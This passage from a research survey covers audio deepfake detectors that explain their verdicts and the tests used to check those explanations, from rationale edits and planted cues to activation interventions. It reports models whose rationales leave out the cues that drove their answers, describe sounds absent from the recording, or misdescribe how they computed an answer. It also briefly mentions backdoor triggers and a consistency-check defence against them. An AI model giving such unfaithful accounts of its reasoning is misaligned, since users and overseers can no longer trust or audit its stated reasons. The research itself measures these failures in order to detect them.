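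But if every recording is fake, a model biased toward answering "fake" will look robust. Granite often labels genuine recordings "fake" when it writes a rationale, so the protection it seems to get from the rationale may be partly this bias. The bias can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma also gets worse on genuine speech when it writes a rationale, and it had no such protection. Granite's one-step answers were also right on only 0.5% and 12.7% of the unaltered recordings for two of the voices, so there were few correct verdicts for the alterations to overturn. The protection also doesn't extend to signal changes, where writing a rationale made all five models worse.

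### A detector for altered recordings

SARA also includes a classifier that tries to detect altered recordings. Its inputs are the confidence of the verdict, whether each of the six passages agrees with the verdict, and the audio model's scores on a separate test of how well it perceives sound. The classifier's F1 is 77.6% overall, 87.1% for wording changes and 77.0% for signal changes.

Wording changes are easier to detect than signal changes, even though they reduce average coherence much less, because a classifier can use any consistent change in coherence, whether up or down. The best results came from LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and can therefore learn that high coherence suggests alteration in Gemma but no alteration in Phi-4. Logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight, so it can't learn such a rule from the same inputs. Its F1 is 13 points lower than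 LightGBM's for wording changes, but less than 5 points lower for signal changes, which reduce coherence in every model.

To apply different rules to different models, the classifier has to identify which model wrote the rationale, and it can do this from the perception scores. These scores are averages over a separate set of recordings, so they are the same for every rationale that a given model writes. Nguyen and Le interpret the weights on these scores as evidence that wording changes alter what the model perceives, but a fixed score can only identify the model, not reflect a change in one recording. If the mix of altered and unaltered examples differed between models, identifying the model would by itself help the classifier.

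The confidence of the verdict seems to matter even more. In the regression for wording changes, its marginal effect on the predicted probability is 0.238, compared with at most 0.040 for the agreement of any passage. For signal changes, the figures are 0.164 and at most 0.028. These comparisons are fair only if the inputs are on similar scales. But an alteration that flips verdicts is likely to change their confidence too, and a classifier could detect that without any rationale. Training the classifier on the six agreement values alone would show how much the contradictions contribute.

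Despite its F1 of 87.1%, the classifier would also be wrong about most of the recordings it flags if few were altered. For wording changes, it has a recall of 92.6% and a precision of 82.2%, so if half of the test examples were altered, it flagged about 20% of the unaltered ones. At those rates, if only 100 of 10,000 incoming recordings were altered, it would correctly flag about 93 of them and wrongly flag almost 2,000 others. Fewer than 5% of its flags would be right.

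The results don't carry over to models with different training either. On rationales from models that had learned from Audio-Flamingo-3's text, F1 fell to 53.7%, below the 66.7% that flagging everything would score on a test set with equal numbers of altered and unaltered recordings. A rule based on the Gemma model in the main experiment would be backwards for the retrained version, because signal changes lowered coherence by 27.4 points in the first but raised it by 27.9 points in the second, whose retraining had probably failed.

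Researchers have tried similar checks on text classifiers. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) deals with inputs that contain a hidden trigger, which an attacker has trained the model to respond to. It describes an existing defence, Chain-of-Scrutiny, that flags an input when the model's reasoning doesn't support its output. It compares such consistency checks with measuring whether the explanation is grounded in the input. Measuring grounding is probably the better way to catch an audio model that gives a wrong verdict and reasons consistent with it.

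### How far the results extend

SARA's detectors learned from machine-written rationales, and several results changed when a different model wrote them. In three of the four models retrained on Audio-Flamingo-3's rationales, signal changes still lowered coherence, but only by 5.6 to 10.0 points. Wording changes overturned 3.9% of Qwen2-Audio's verdicts, down from 31.5%, and 11.7% of Phi-4's, down from 52.6%. The loss of coherence after signal changes is therefore fairly robust, but its size and the effects of wording changes depend heavily on the training text.

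The experiments also cover only English speech and models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Nguyen and Le suggest that larger models might reason better and avoid some of the losses, but size alone doesn't make a model resistant to noise. In Xiao and Dang's tests, noise, echo and compression lowered the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model, from 78% to 70% on ASVspoof 2019. The model gave one-step answers in those tests, so the results don't show what happens to its rationales.

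VeriSpoof comes closest to reporting a conflicting result. When the model wrote a rationale before its verdict, simple processing such as filtering or a change of volume lowered its accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.0% on ASVspoof 2019 and from 98.8% to 98.0% on In the Wild. Its one-step answers did about as well. Writing the reasons first therefore does not necessarily make a model fragile.

VeriSpoof's training included this kind of processing, however, and that seems to be essential. Xiao and Dang tested one-step answers from versions early in training. Versions trained without processed examples treated the effects of processing as evidence about the voice, with error rates of 12% to 27%. Applying the same processing to both genuine and fake training recordings reduced the error rates to between 2% and 8%, because processing no longer predicted the label. Giving the model information about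 the processing brought no consistent further improvement.

Noise and compression remained harder than filtering. They reduced the balanced accuracy of VeriSpoof's one-step answers from 99.7% to about 93% on ASVspoof 2019, and from 100% to 90% on LibriSeVoc, another collection of synthetic speech. Xiao and Dang don't report the verdicts VeriSpoof gives for these copies after writing a rationale, and they didn't test wording changes designed to mislead the model. VeriSpoof's results show that training can prevent some of the damage from signal changes, but not whether it would prevent a case like Gemma's, in which both the rationale and the verdict are wrong.

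## Does the verdict actually depend on the stated reasons?

A rationale can match the verdict on every recording without influencing it. For example, a detector might recognise fakes by a faint buzz but have learned from its training examples to write about robotic pitch. Replacing its rationale with any other text would not change its verdict.

Editing the rationale while keeping the recording and the question the same can show whether the verdict depends on the stated reasons, but it doesn't test what led the model to give those reasons. For example, telephone hum might lead a model to write "lively pitch and audible breaths", and those words might then lead it to answer "real". Editing the words would change the answer, so the model would pass the test even though its rationale never mentions the hum.

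### Four ways to edit a rationale

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four ways to edit a text model's written reasoning, and most later work uses some version of them.

| Edit | Procedure | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for an answer | The missing sentences mattered | The model had probably settled on its answer by then |
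| Inserted mistake | Replace one sentence with a false version and let the model continue from there | The model uses the content | The model may be ignoring the content |
| Paraphrase | Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | The exact wording carried hidden information, or the rewording changed the meaning | The exact wording didn't matter |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | The words mattered | The words weren't needed |

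For three of the edits, a changed answer is evidence that the verdict depends on the stated reasons, but for paraphrasing it is evidence against this. The filler edit also tests whether a long rationale improves the answer only because each extra token gives the model more computation, whatever the rationale says. If so, filler dots should help as much as words.

Lanham and colleagues applied the edits to a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling its reasoning 100 times per question. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

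| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy on any task, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so neither extra computation nor a code hidden in its wording explains why reasoning helped. The effects of the other two edits varied widely by task. On ARC Easy, the model almost always gave the same answer after its reasoning was edited, while on AQuA the answer often changed.

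A verdict can depend on the reasoning without being improved by it. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it made the model worse. Granite and Gemma also became less accurate in SARA when they wrote a rationale, so writing it must have changed some of their verdicts. But we can't tell from the loss of accuracy whether the rationale's content caused those changes or just the several hundred extra tokens.

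Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its written reasoning when it can't do the task without it. They also found that larger models relied on it less on most of the tasks tested. If this carries over to sound, a detector whose one-step answers are already 98% correct would probably depend little on its written reasons, while a model that has to count telephone rings or compare two speakers would depend on them more.

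### The same edits on audio models

Mousavi and colleagues applied the four edits to audio models in 2025. In the first version of their paper, they tested Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The questions came from two benchmarks. SAKURA has 500 multiple-choice questions on each of four subjects (a speaker's gender, language and emotion, and animal sounds), and MMAR has 1,000 harder questions about audio from real videos. The models generated three rationales for each question, and the researchers measured how often the answer stayed the same after an edit.

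Mousavi and colleagues replaced random parts of the rationale with dots, in steps of 5%, and the answers changed more often as more words disappeared. The effect was weakest when SALMONN judged a speaker's gender, so those answers may have come more directly from the audio. Cutting sentences from the end of the rationale or inserting mistakes into it changed the answers sharply. Paraphrasing changed some answers at first, but they stayed fairly stable after that. The researchers concluded that the rationales of audio models, unlike those of text models, generally seem faithful.

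Model size, rather than sound, may explain most of the contrast with text models. Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN are less than a tenth the size of the model that Lanham and colleagues used for most of their tests, and smaller text models also relied more on their reasoning. The truncation result may also have a simpler explanation. If the final sentence of a rationale names the answer, cutting it removes the conclusion along with the evidence. A model that is unsure without its rationale may then pick another option, which lowers the score even if the earlier sentences had no effect.

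The larger problem is that a model could do well on all four edits without having listened to the recording. It could invent a sound, describe it, and answer from that description. The later version of the paper therefore also tests whether the rationale reflects the audio. It applies the edits to newer models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, and concludes more cautiously that the reasoning often fits the answer but is not always well grounded in the recording, which Mousavi and colleagues call a "multimodal disconnect". This is compatible with the earlier conclusion, which concerned the step from text to answer and not the step from sound to text.

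### A detector trained to follow its own evidence

Xiao and Dang trained VeriSpoof to base its verdict on its stated reasons, rather than only testing whether it does. Its rationales have fixed fields that describe the signal (such as its loudness and noise level), the recording conditions, the synthetic parts of the recording, and the kind of system that produced them. The decision comes last, and the rule is that the recording is a spoof if the rationale lists at least one synthetic span and genuine if it lists none. For an eight-second excerpt of the bank message, a correct rationale would list a synthetic span from 0 to 8 seconds, followed by the decision "spoof".

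This rule held for every ordinary training example, but that wasn't enough to make the model use it. When Xiao and Dang replaced the stated span with a statement that no segment was synthetic, a version trained only on ordinary examples still answered "spoof" for 42% of the recordings from unseen generators in MLAAD, a multilingual collection of synthetic speech. This is probably because the audio and the stated span always pointed to the same label in training, so a model could ignore the span and decide from the audio without making more mistakes.

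Xiao and Dang therefore added counterfactual examples. In 20% of the rationale examples, they reversed the localisation, either deleting a real span or inserting a false one, and set the decision to match the reversed text. Training then penalises a model that ignores the text and decides from the audio, because it gets all of these examples wrong. The training signal in these examples covered only the decision, so training did not reward the model for writing false spans itself.

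With this training, the model followed the reversal on every test set. Xiao and Dang also tried edits that were absent from training, to check that the model hadn't just learned to react to one phrase:

- When they paraphrased the reversed localisation, the decision followed it in 99.5% of cases, up from 73.8% without counterfactual training. The lowest rate on any test set was 96%, for the unseen MLAAD generators.
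- When they inserted a synthetic span, the decision followed it in every case.
- When they contradicted the statements about the signal or the recording conditions, the decision never changed.

Xiao and Dang intended the last result, since those statements aren't supposed to count as evidence of a fake. But it also means that the localisation alone determines the verdict, and most of the rationale has no demonstrated effect on it.

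The localisation explains more for some recordings than for others. If a forger has replaced one word in a genuine sentence, a half-second span shows the analyst where to listen. But if the entire message is synthetic, "synthetic from 0 to 8 seconds" adds little to the verdict. The model must have based that statement on something in the sound, and the edits can't show what.

The training also removes a possible warning sign, which is a conflict between the verdict and the written reasons. In most of SARA's detectors, when the verdict conflicted with a passage on clean recordings, the verdict was usually right. VeriSpoof's verdict can no longer make up for a bad description. If the model wrongly writes that nothing is synthetic, it will almost certainly answer "genuine" too, and the output will look coherent.

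### Does it reason this way when left alone?

The edits show what VeriSpoof does when the text conflicts with the audio. In normal use they usually don't conflict, so the model could in principle follow the text only when someone has tampered with it and otherwise decide from the audio. The paraphrased and inserted spans make this less likely, because the model would have to recognise forms of tampering it hadn't seen. Training also seems unlikely to have taught the model to switch, because following the localisation gives the right answer in both kinds of training example.

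Unedited outputs provide a second line of evidence. VeriSpoof can give its verdict directly or write a rationale first. If the rationale had no influence, the two verdicts should nearly always match. Xiao and Dang compared them on 500 recordings from each test set. The Base model was trained on about 380,000 recordings, and the Plus model on about four million more. The table shows accuracy in percent.

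| Test set | Base, one-step | Base, with rationale | Plus, one-step | Plus, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| In the Wild | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| MLAAD, unseen generators | 85.8 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| HAD (a few words replaced) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 48.4 | 97.6 |
| PartialEdit (edited speech) | 78.4 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.6 |

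On ordinary fakes from familiar collections, the rationale makes almost no difference. On PartialEdit, it changes about a fifth of the Base model's verdicts, always from wrong to right. Because there are only two labels, the published accuracy and agreement rates are enough to calculate how often each verdict is right when the two differ. Over nine test sets without added processing, the Base model's one-step verdict differs from its verdict after a rationale on 282 of 4,500 recordings, and the verdict after a rationale is right on 250 of them. On ASVspoof 5 and In the Wild, however, the one-step verdict is right in 11 of the 16 disagreements.

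Xiao and Dang explain the gap by saying that a one-step answer summarises the whole recording, whereas writing the spans first makes the model inspect it piece by piece. Differences in training could account for some of the gap. The rationale training used three collections of partly fake speech, including HAD and PartialEdit, so the model learned to find short edits mainly when writing a rationale. The Plus model's near-chance one-step accuracy on HAD also looks more like an effect of the added training data than a limit of one-step answers. A filler test, which replaces the localisation with dots, would help. If the dots produced the same improvement, the content of the localisation would not be the cause.

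An experiment with the order of the fields shows that a rationale can make a verdict less accurate. VeriSpoof can also judge whether two fake recordings came from the same generator. In one training run, the rationale compared general attributes, such as the type of synthesiser, before stating whether the recordings had the same "fingerprint", the traces a particular generator leaves. In another, the fingerprint came first. The hardest test pairs came from different generators that shared every attribute. The model judged 67% of these pairs correctly with the fingerprint first, but only 31% with the attributes first, because it tended to answer "same source" after writing that the attributes matched.

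Nobody edited the text in this experiment, so it is some evidence that VeriSpoof's decisions depend on its writing in normal use. It is weaker evidence about which order is best, because a version built on a different language model got 76% right with the attributes first, and the final Base model got only 42% right with the fingerprint first. Xiao and Dang attribute the 42% to poorer perception of these pairs, since the one-step answers got worse too. Neither of the two runs they compared included counterfactual examples. The experiment also covered only the comparison of sources, so it doesn't show how field order affects a verdict of "real" or "fake".

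### Planting a cue and looking for it in the rationale

Another kind of test changes the input instead of the rationale. If a planted cue changes the answer, a complete explanation should mention the cue. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, prefer this approach because it makes fewer assumptions. They argue that an edited rationale may look unlike anything the model would write, and that edit tests don't account for the possibility that a hidden factor drives both the rationale and the answer.

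Researchers asked vision-language models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, using 100 questions. Each question came in two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and the other with the same cue pointing to the wrong one. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option. Others were in the image, such as a thicker outline around one of the objects. For cases in which a model was right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, the researchers had GPT-4.1 decide whether the model's rationale gave the cue as a reason, mentioned it but dismissed it, or left it out.

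Rationales from models without reinforcement learning for reasoning almost never gave the cue as a reason. Rationales from models with such training did so much more often, but mostly for obvious cues. They often cited a written hint, less often a cue in the image, and hardly ever the thickness of an outline or the left-right position of an object.

The pattern was similar for cues that models had picked up from ordinary training data. When classifying birds as water birds or land birds, all the models cited the scenery in a significant share of their rationales. When deciding whether a celebrity was blond, none cited gender as a reason, although gender affected their answers and many rationales mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue if it seems reasonable to rely on it, but they have no theory that explains the difference.

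Some of the rationales contradicted their answers. One describes a refrigerator as farther away than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. These contradictions were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a contradiction can reveal an influence that the rationale doesn't mention. But they were less common with visual cues than with written ones. If audio models behave like vision models, a cue such as telephone hum could change the verdict without the rationale mentioning the hum or contradicting the verdict.

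The planted-cue test would be easy to adapt. Early versions of VeriSpoof wrongly treated simple processing, such as a high-pass filter, as evidence about the voice. One could select recordings whose verdict reverses when the filter is applied, then count how many of the new rationales mention the missing low frequencies.

### Is leaving out a cue unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation involves many processes at once, and no short text can describe them all. A rationale may leave out one influence and still mention others that mattered.

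Researchers inserted hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" into questions for three small text models. When a hint changed the answer, the rationale failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. The researchers then tested these supposedly unfaithful rationales in two other ways. When they replaced the rationale with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In the other test, they retrained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether the answer it gave without a rationale changed. For one model, at least half of the rationales contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This shows that the model relies on the information in that step, but not that it uses the step when it reads its own rationale.

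They also generated 128 rationales for each question, to see whether the model would mention the hint if it had more chances. If c of the n rationales that accompany a changed answer mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen rationales mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor's hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 rationales in one model but stayed below 50% in the other two. For hints hidden in the formatting of the question, extra attempts made little difference.

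The measure shows that a model can mention the hint, which gives some support to the idea that single rationales are incomplete. It is much less informative about the rationale a user gets. If only 10 of 100 rationales mention the hint, faithful@16 is 84%, but a user who reads one rationale has a 90% chance of not learning about the hint.

Their most relevant result for audio comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that bypasses it. Some of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the rationale even when the rationale didn't mention the hint. Similarly, telephone hum could lead an audio model to describe only the natural features of a voice, and that description could then produce the verdict "real". The stated reasons would help cause the verdict, but an analyst would still need to know about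 the hum.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, defend the position that Zaman and Srivastava criticise, but both sides agree that an explanation need not report every internal computation and that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to disclose every factor that was critical to the conclusion. They also require each stated step to matter to the conclusion and the conclusion to depend on the reasoning. They want the reasoning to be sound as well, but are less strict about this because a faithful explanation may report reasoning that really was bad.

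Under this standard, a rationale may omit a cue that slightly raised the probability of "real", but not one that reversed the verdict. This seems the right standard for a forensic analyst, since an opposing expert would want to know about anything that could have changed the result. To apply it, the analyst needs to know which cues were critical, and can't learn that from the rationale alone.

### Do the tests reach the model's reasoning at all?

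Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise the more basic objection that all these tests compare one output with another. The tests can show that a model's answers and explanations fit together under various changes, which the paper calls self-consistency, but not what computation produced them. A model could pass these tests while using separate internal processes for its answer and its explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

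They support the argument by running the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The tests gave widely different results, which would be odd if they all measured one property. They also criticise the inserted-mistake test for assuming that the model needs its reasoning. A model that can answer from the question alone may ignore the mistake. Similarly, an audio model that hears the answer clearly could ignore a false sentence about the recording and get a low faithfulness score, even though most users would want it to ignore that sentence.

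Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, measures how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. It measures a word's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when the word is added while different combinations of the other words are hidden. An audio version could do the same with stretches of the recording. If one noisy second strongly affected the verdict but barely affected the rationale, the two would probably rest on different evidence. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP another measure of self-consistency, though somewhat closer to the model's workings.

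Their objection is strongest against claims about the whole process. If an edit changes the verdict, then the text affects the verdict under those conditions, whatever the internal mechanism. For VeriSpoof, such a change shows that the stated span can control the decision, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the span.

Asking experts to spot unfaithful reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 rationales from four text models on logic, factual knowledge, maths and biology. They looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps or reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance.

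| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged 23% of the rationales with right answers unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers. Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for faithfulness, and a more accurate model isn't necessarily more faithful. On algebra problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 88.6% accurate and 26% of its rationales were unfaithful, while Llama 3.1-8B was 75.3% accurate and 22% of its rationales were unfaithful.

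But the labels describe how the reasoning reads. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's actual reasoning and treat the visible signs as a practical substitute. The two experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.81 in every subject, after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. This shows that they applied the criteria in the same way, but it doesn't show that the criteria pick out unfaithful reasoning. A skipped step may be too obvious to write down. And if a detector relied on a buzz above 7 kHz but wrote a coherent argument about robotic pitch, a reader couldn't tell from the text that the argument was unfaithful.

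### Looking inside the model

Barez and colleagues want researchers to check the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the input and writing. They propose finding the activations that correspond to a step in the reasoning, removing or replacing them, and measuring the effect on later steps and on the answer. For the bank message, researchers could run a detector on the synthetic recording and on a genuine one, copy the activations that represent "flat pitch" from the synthetic run into the genuine one, and see whether the verdict changes to "fake".

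An example from text models shows what such work can reveal. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an approximate calculation with something like a lookup table for the digits. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. The explanation was a clear and correct account of addition, but it did not describe what the model had done.

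Activation methods also have problems, which Barez and colleagues describe. An intervention can disturb more than the intended concept, detailed analyses of large models are resource-intensive, and most methods examine single tokens, although a reasoning step covers many. Less intensive methods often show only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

VeriSpoof's components illustrate that last point. Xiao and Dang trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the internal states of versions built on different language models. One task was to name a speech synthesiser's acoustic model, which determines how the words should sound, when it was combined with other parts in a new way. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the language model, a probe on the audio encoder was right 87% of the time, but the system's answers were right only 52% of the time,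 about the same as guessing. With MiniCPM5-2B, the probe was right 84% of the time and the answers 86%, so both systems had the information but only this one used it in its answers.

The time spans written in the rationale also carry less information about where speech is synthetic than the model's internal states do. A small classifier attached to VeriSpoof's language model labels each 0.16-second stretch as genuine or synthetic. On two collections with many short edits, it detected synthetic speech with F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.82. The rationale's spans and the true spans shared only 0.25 and 0.31 of the total time that either covered, equivalent to F1 scores of roughly 0.40 and 0.47. A rationale can therefore poorly summarize evidence that the model detected accurately, even when the final decision depends on the rationale's content.

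Another approach is to build a model whose internal evidence is labelled from the start. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for emotions in faces. The system converts an image into a short list of numbers, one for each facial muscle movement, such as a lowered brow, and bases its verdict on this list alone. A causal graph, which maps each movement to the emotions it should count towards, guides the training. Setting a movement's number to zero must change an emotion's score if the graph connects the two, and must leave the score unchanged otherwise.

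The researchers checked the result on recordings of people in pain, for which an established formula defines the relevant movements. Agreement between the movements the system relied on and those in the formula rose from 0.08 to 0.57, while the system's AUC for detecting pain fell from 0.83 to 0.79. They also connected the list to a language model and made the model less likely to mention movements with low numbers. Removing a movement from the list then removed it from the explanation, which didn't happen reliably when the language model wrote freely. A similar audio detector could have separate numbers for breathing, pitch variation and background noise.

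As with VeriSpoof, this training makes the system follow the structure it receives, whether or not that structure is right. In a test on seven emotions, training raised agreement with the graph from 0.50 to 0.84. When the researchers had estimated the graph from data, agreement with the movements visible in the faces stayed at 0.24, no better than without the training. It reached 0.59 only with a graph based on established knowledge of facial expressions.

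## Are the sounds described in the rationale really in the recording?

A rationale can agree with the verdict, and even determine it, while describing sounds that aren't in the recording. To catch this, someone has to check the rationale against the audio.

### Rationales about silence

The simplest check is to remove the sound and see whether the model's reasoning changes. Mousavi and colleagues asked Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni questions about recordings, then asked again with each recording replaced by silence. A text model rated how closely the new reasoning matched the original, from 1 (opposite conclusions) to 5 (the same meaning).

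| Reasoning similarity with silent audio | Animal sounds | Language | Gender | Emotion | MMAR | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 3.01 | 2.63 | 2.87 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.35 | 2.40 | 2.95 | 2.64 | 2.81 | 3.39 |

For comparison, silencing only 20% of the recording gave Audio Flamingo 3 scores of 4.0 to 4.6. When the whole recording was silenced, Audio Flamingo 3 often still described sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it couldn't hear anything, which is the right response and lowers the similarity score. But the two models' scores differ by only about a quarter of a point on MMAU, and Qwen2.5-Omni scores slightly higher on questions about the speaker's gender. Adding noise 100 times as powerful as the recording had much the same effect as silence.

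A high similarity score doesn't prove that the model invented a sound, because the question alone can suggest an argument. For example, "Why is the dog barking?" tells the model that there is a dog, even without the audio. MMAU questions seem especially likely to give away information like this. *Escape the Language Prior* reports that one version of Qwen3-Omni answered 46% of a random sample of MMAU questions correctly with silent audio, compared with 70% with the real audio. This may be why both models' similarity scores are highest on MMAU. A rationale that describes barking in a silent file is still false, even if the question suggested it.

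Mousavi and colleagues also silenced random parts of each recording. Accuracy and reasoning stayed fairly stable until more than 60% of the sound was gone. The models may ignore much of the audio, or any short stretch may be enough to identify a speaker's gender or an animal's call, in which case a careful listener might do just as well.

### Fluent rationales, wrong measurements

Silence is an extreme case. Testing rationales about ordinary recordings requires a record of what they contain, which SEAR provides for two deepfake collections, ASVspoof 2019 and 2021. Wan and colleagues measured 35 acoustic features of every recording. Twenty of these are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), numbers that summarise the shape of the sound's spectrum. The others include measures of loudness, pitch, silence and high-frequency energy.

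The next step was to find the features that distinguish fake speech from genuine speech. A feature qualified if its averages for fake and genuine recordings were at least half a standard deviation apart and its AUC was at least 0.70. It could also qualify for a single type of fake, with an AUC of at least 0.80. For each feature, software chose the range of values that best separated the two classes. If a recording's value falls in that range, the feature counts as an anomaly, and the most discriminating anomaly is the recording's main cue.

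SEAR sets four tasks:

- say whether the recording is genuine or fake
- pick the main cue from a list of options
- pick the measured value of a given feature
- write a rationale

The table gives results in percent for the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. Guessing would score about 25% on the two tasks in the middle columns. The last column gives BERTScore, which measures how similar the model's rationale is to a reference rationale by comparing the meanings of their words.

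| Model | Verdict (macro-F1) | Main cue | Measured value | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 39.1 | 24.2 | 23.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 | 83.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 22.3 | 84.0 |
| MOSS-Audio | 23.5 | 11.8 | 23.5 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 84.6 |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 12.5 | 83.3 |

None of the models did better than guessing on either measurement task. Several did clearly worse, which can't be chance with 2,000 recordings, so they must have systematically chosen certain wrong options. Yet the text similarity scores are all between 83% and 85%, which makes them almost useless for measuring grounding. Qwen2.5-Omni's rationales had a text similarity of 83.6%, but a GPT-4o-mini judge that compared them with the reference evidence gave them an average of 1.17 out of 5.

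A human expert would probably also fail the measurement tasks, because nobody can hear the average value of the seventh MFCC. A model could correctly describe the bank message as flat and still not know how many hertz its pitch varied by. The features don't include a direct measure of breathing, so a true remark about missing breaths would earn no credit. SEAR therefore shows that these models can't supply the measurements a forensic report might contain, but it is weaker evidence that their everyday descriptions are false.

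Wan and colleagues then tested whether better evidence leads to better answers. They gave four of the models context from the two measurement tasks, containing either the model's own answers alone or those answers plus the correct information. The correct information raised the judge's grounding score by 0.6 to 1.3 points in every case. But it did not reliably improve the verdict, so a model can repeat a true fact about a recording without drawing the right conclusion from it. Compared with asking for the verdict directly, the EER improved in four of eight cases, by at most 1.6 points, and MiniCPM-o's got 14.7 points worse on ASVspoof 2019.

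### How well do the models hear?

Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly how well SARA's five detectors perceive audio. They took questions with known answers from two general audio benchmarks, MMSU and MMAU-Pro, and sorted them into the six aspects of speech that the rationales cover. The perception score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Before the models were trained to detect deepfakes and write rationales, Qwen2-Audio had the highest average score, at 49.4%, and Gemma the lowest, at 42.5%. After that training, scores were 1.7 points lower on average, a difference that may be due to chance.

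| Perception score, original model (%) | Disfluency | Liveliness | Prosody | Quality | Style | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 48.8 | 62.9 | 50.9 | 49.7 | 51.7 | 32.4 |
| Phi-4 | 39.0 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 73.4 |
| Granite | 49.3 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 57.1 | 37.9 | 52.7 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 27.2 | 65.3 | 41.9 | 60.7 | 47.6 | 18.5 |
| Gemma | 46.0 | 53.5 | 42.3 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 25.7 |

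The averages hide large differences between models. Phi-4 answered 73% of the questions about speed correctly, while Audio-Flamingo-3 answered only 18% correctly. A confident claim about speed should therefore carry less weight if Audio-Flamingo-3 wrote it.

The score doesn't show how many statements in the rationales are false, because the questions concern other recordings. A model might recognise breathing in a benchmark clip and still mention breaths in the bank message only because its training examples often did. It might also fail a benchmark question because of the wording. A model with a poor score can still give accurate verdicts, as Qwen2-Audio did on 98% of clean recordings. It presumably relied on something in the signal that the benchmark questions don't test and its rationales don't mention.

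### Words in place of sounds

Audio models invent descriptions partly because they often reason about what somebody says instead of how it sounds. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), from StepFun, calls this "textual surrogate reasoning". For example, a model explaining why a song is melancholy may cite sad lyrics instead of the minor key and falling melody. The report attributes this to training, since most audio models learn to reason from rationales written by text models, which can only process words.

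Mousavi and colleagues found a similar bias when they silenced either the speech or the background sounds in recordings where the correct answer depends on both. The models relied mostly on the speech. Their answers were further from the reference when only the speech remained than when only the background did, perhaps because it is easier to make up a setting from a conversation than the reverse. For instance, a model might describe a busy office because a man mentions his bank.

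The researchers also added a synthetic voice that repeated a wrong answer, no louder than the original sound. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly more robust. The misleading words are in the recording, so a rationale that quotes them is grounded, but it is a mistake to treat a voice saying "cat" as evidence about an animal that is barking.

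Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured how much models gain from a recording beyond its words. They had a synthetic voice read out the transcript of each recording, which keeps the words but replaces the speaker, the intonation and the background. The gain is

recording gain = accuracy with the original recording − accuracy with the synthetic reading

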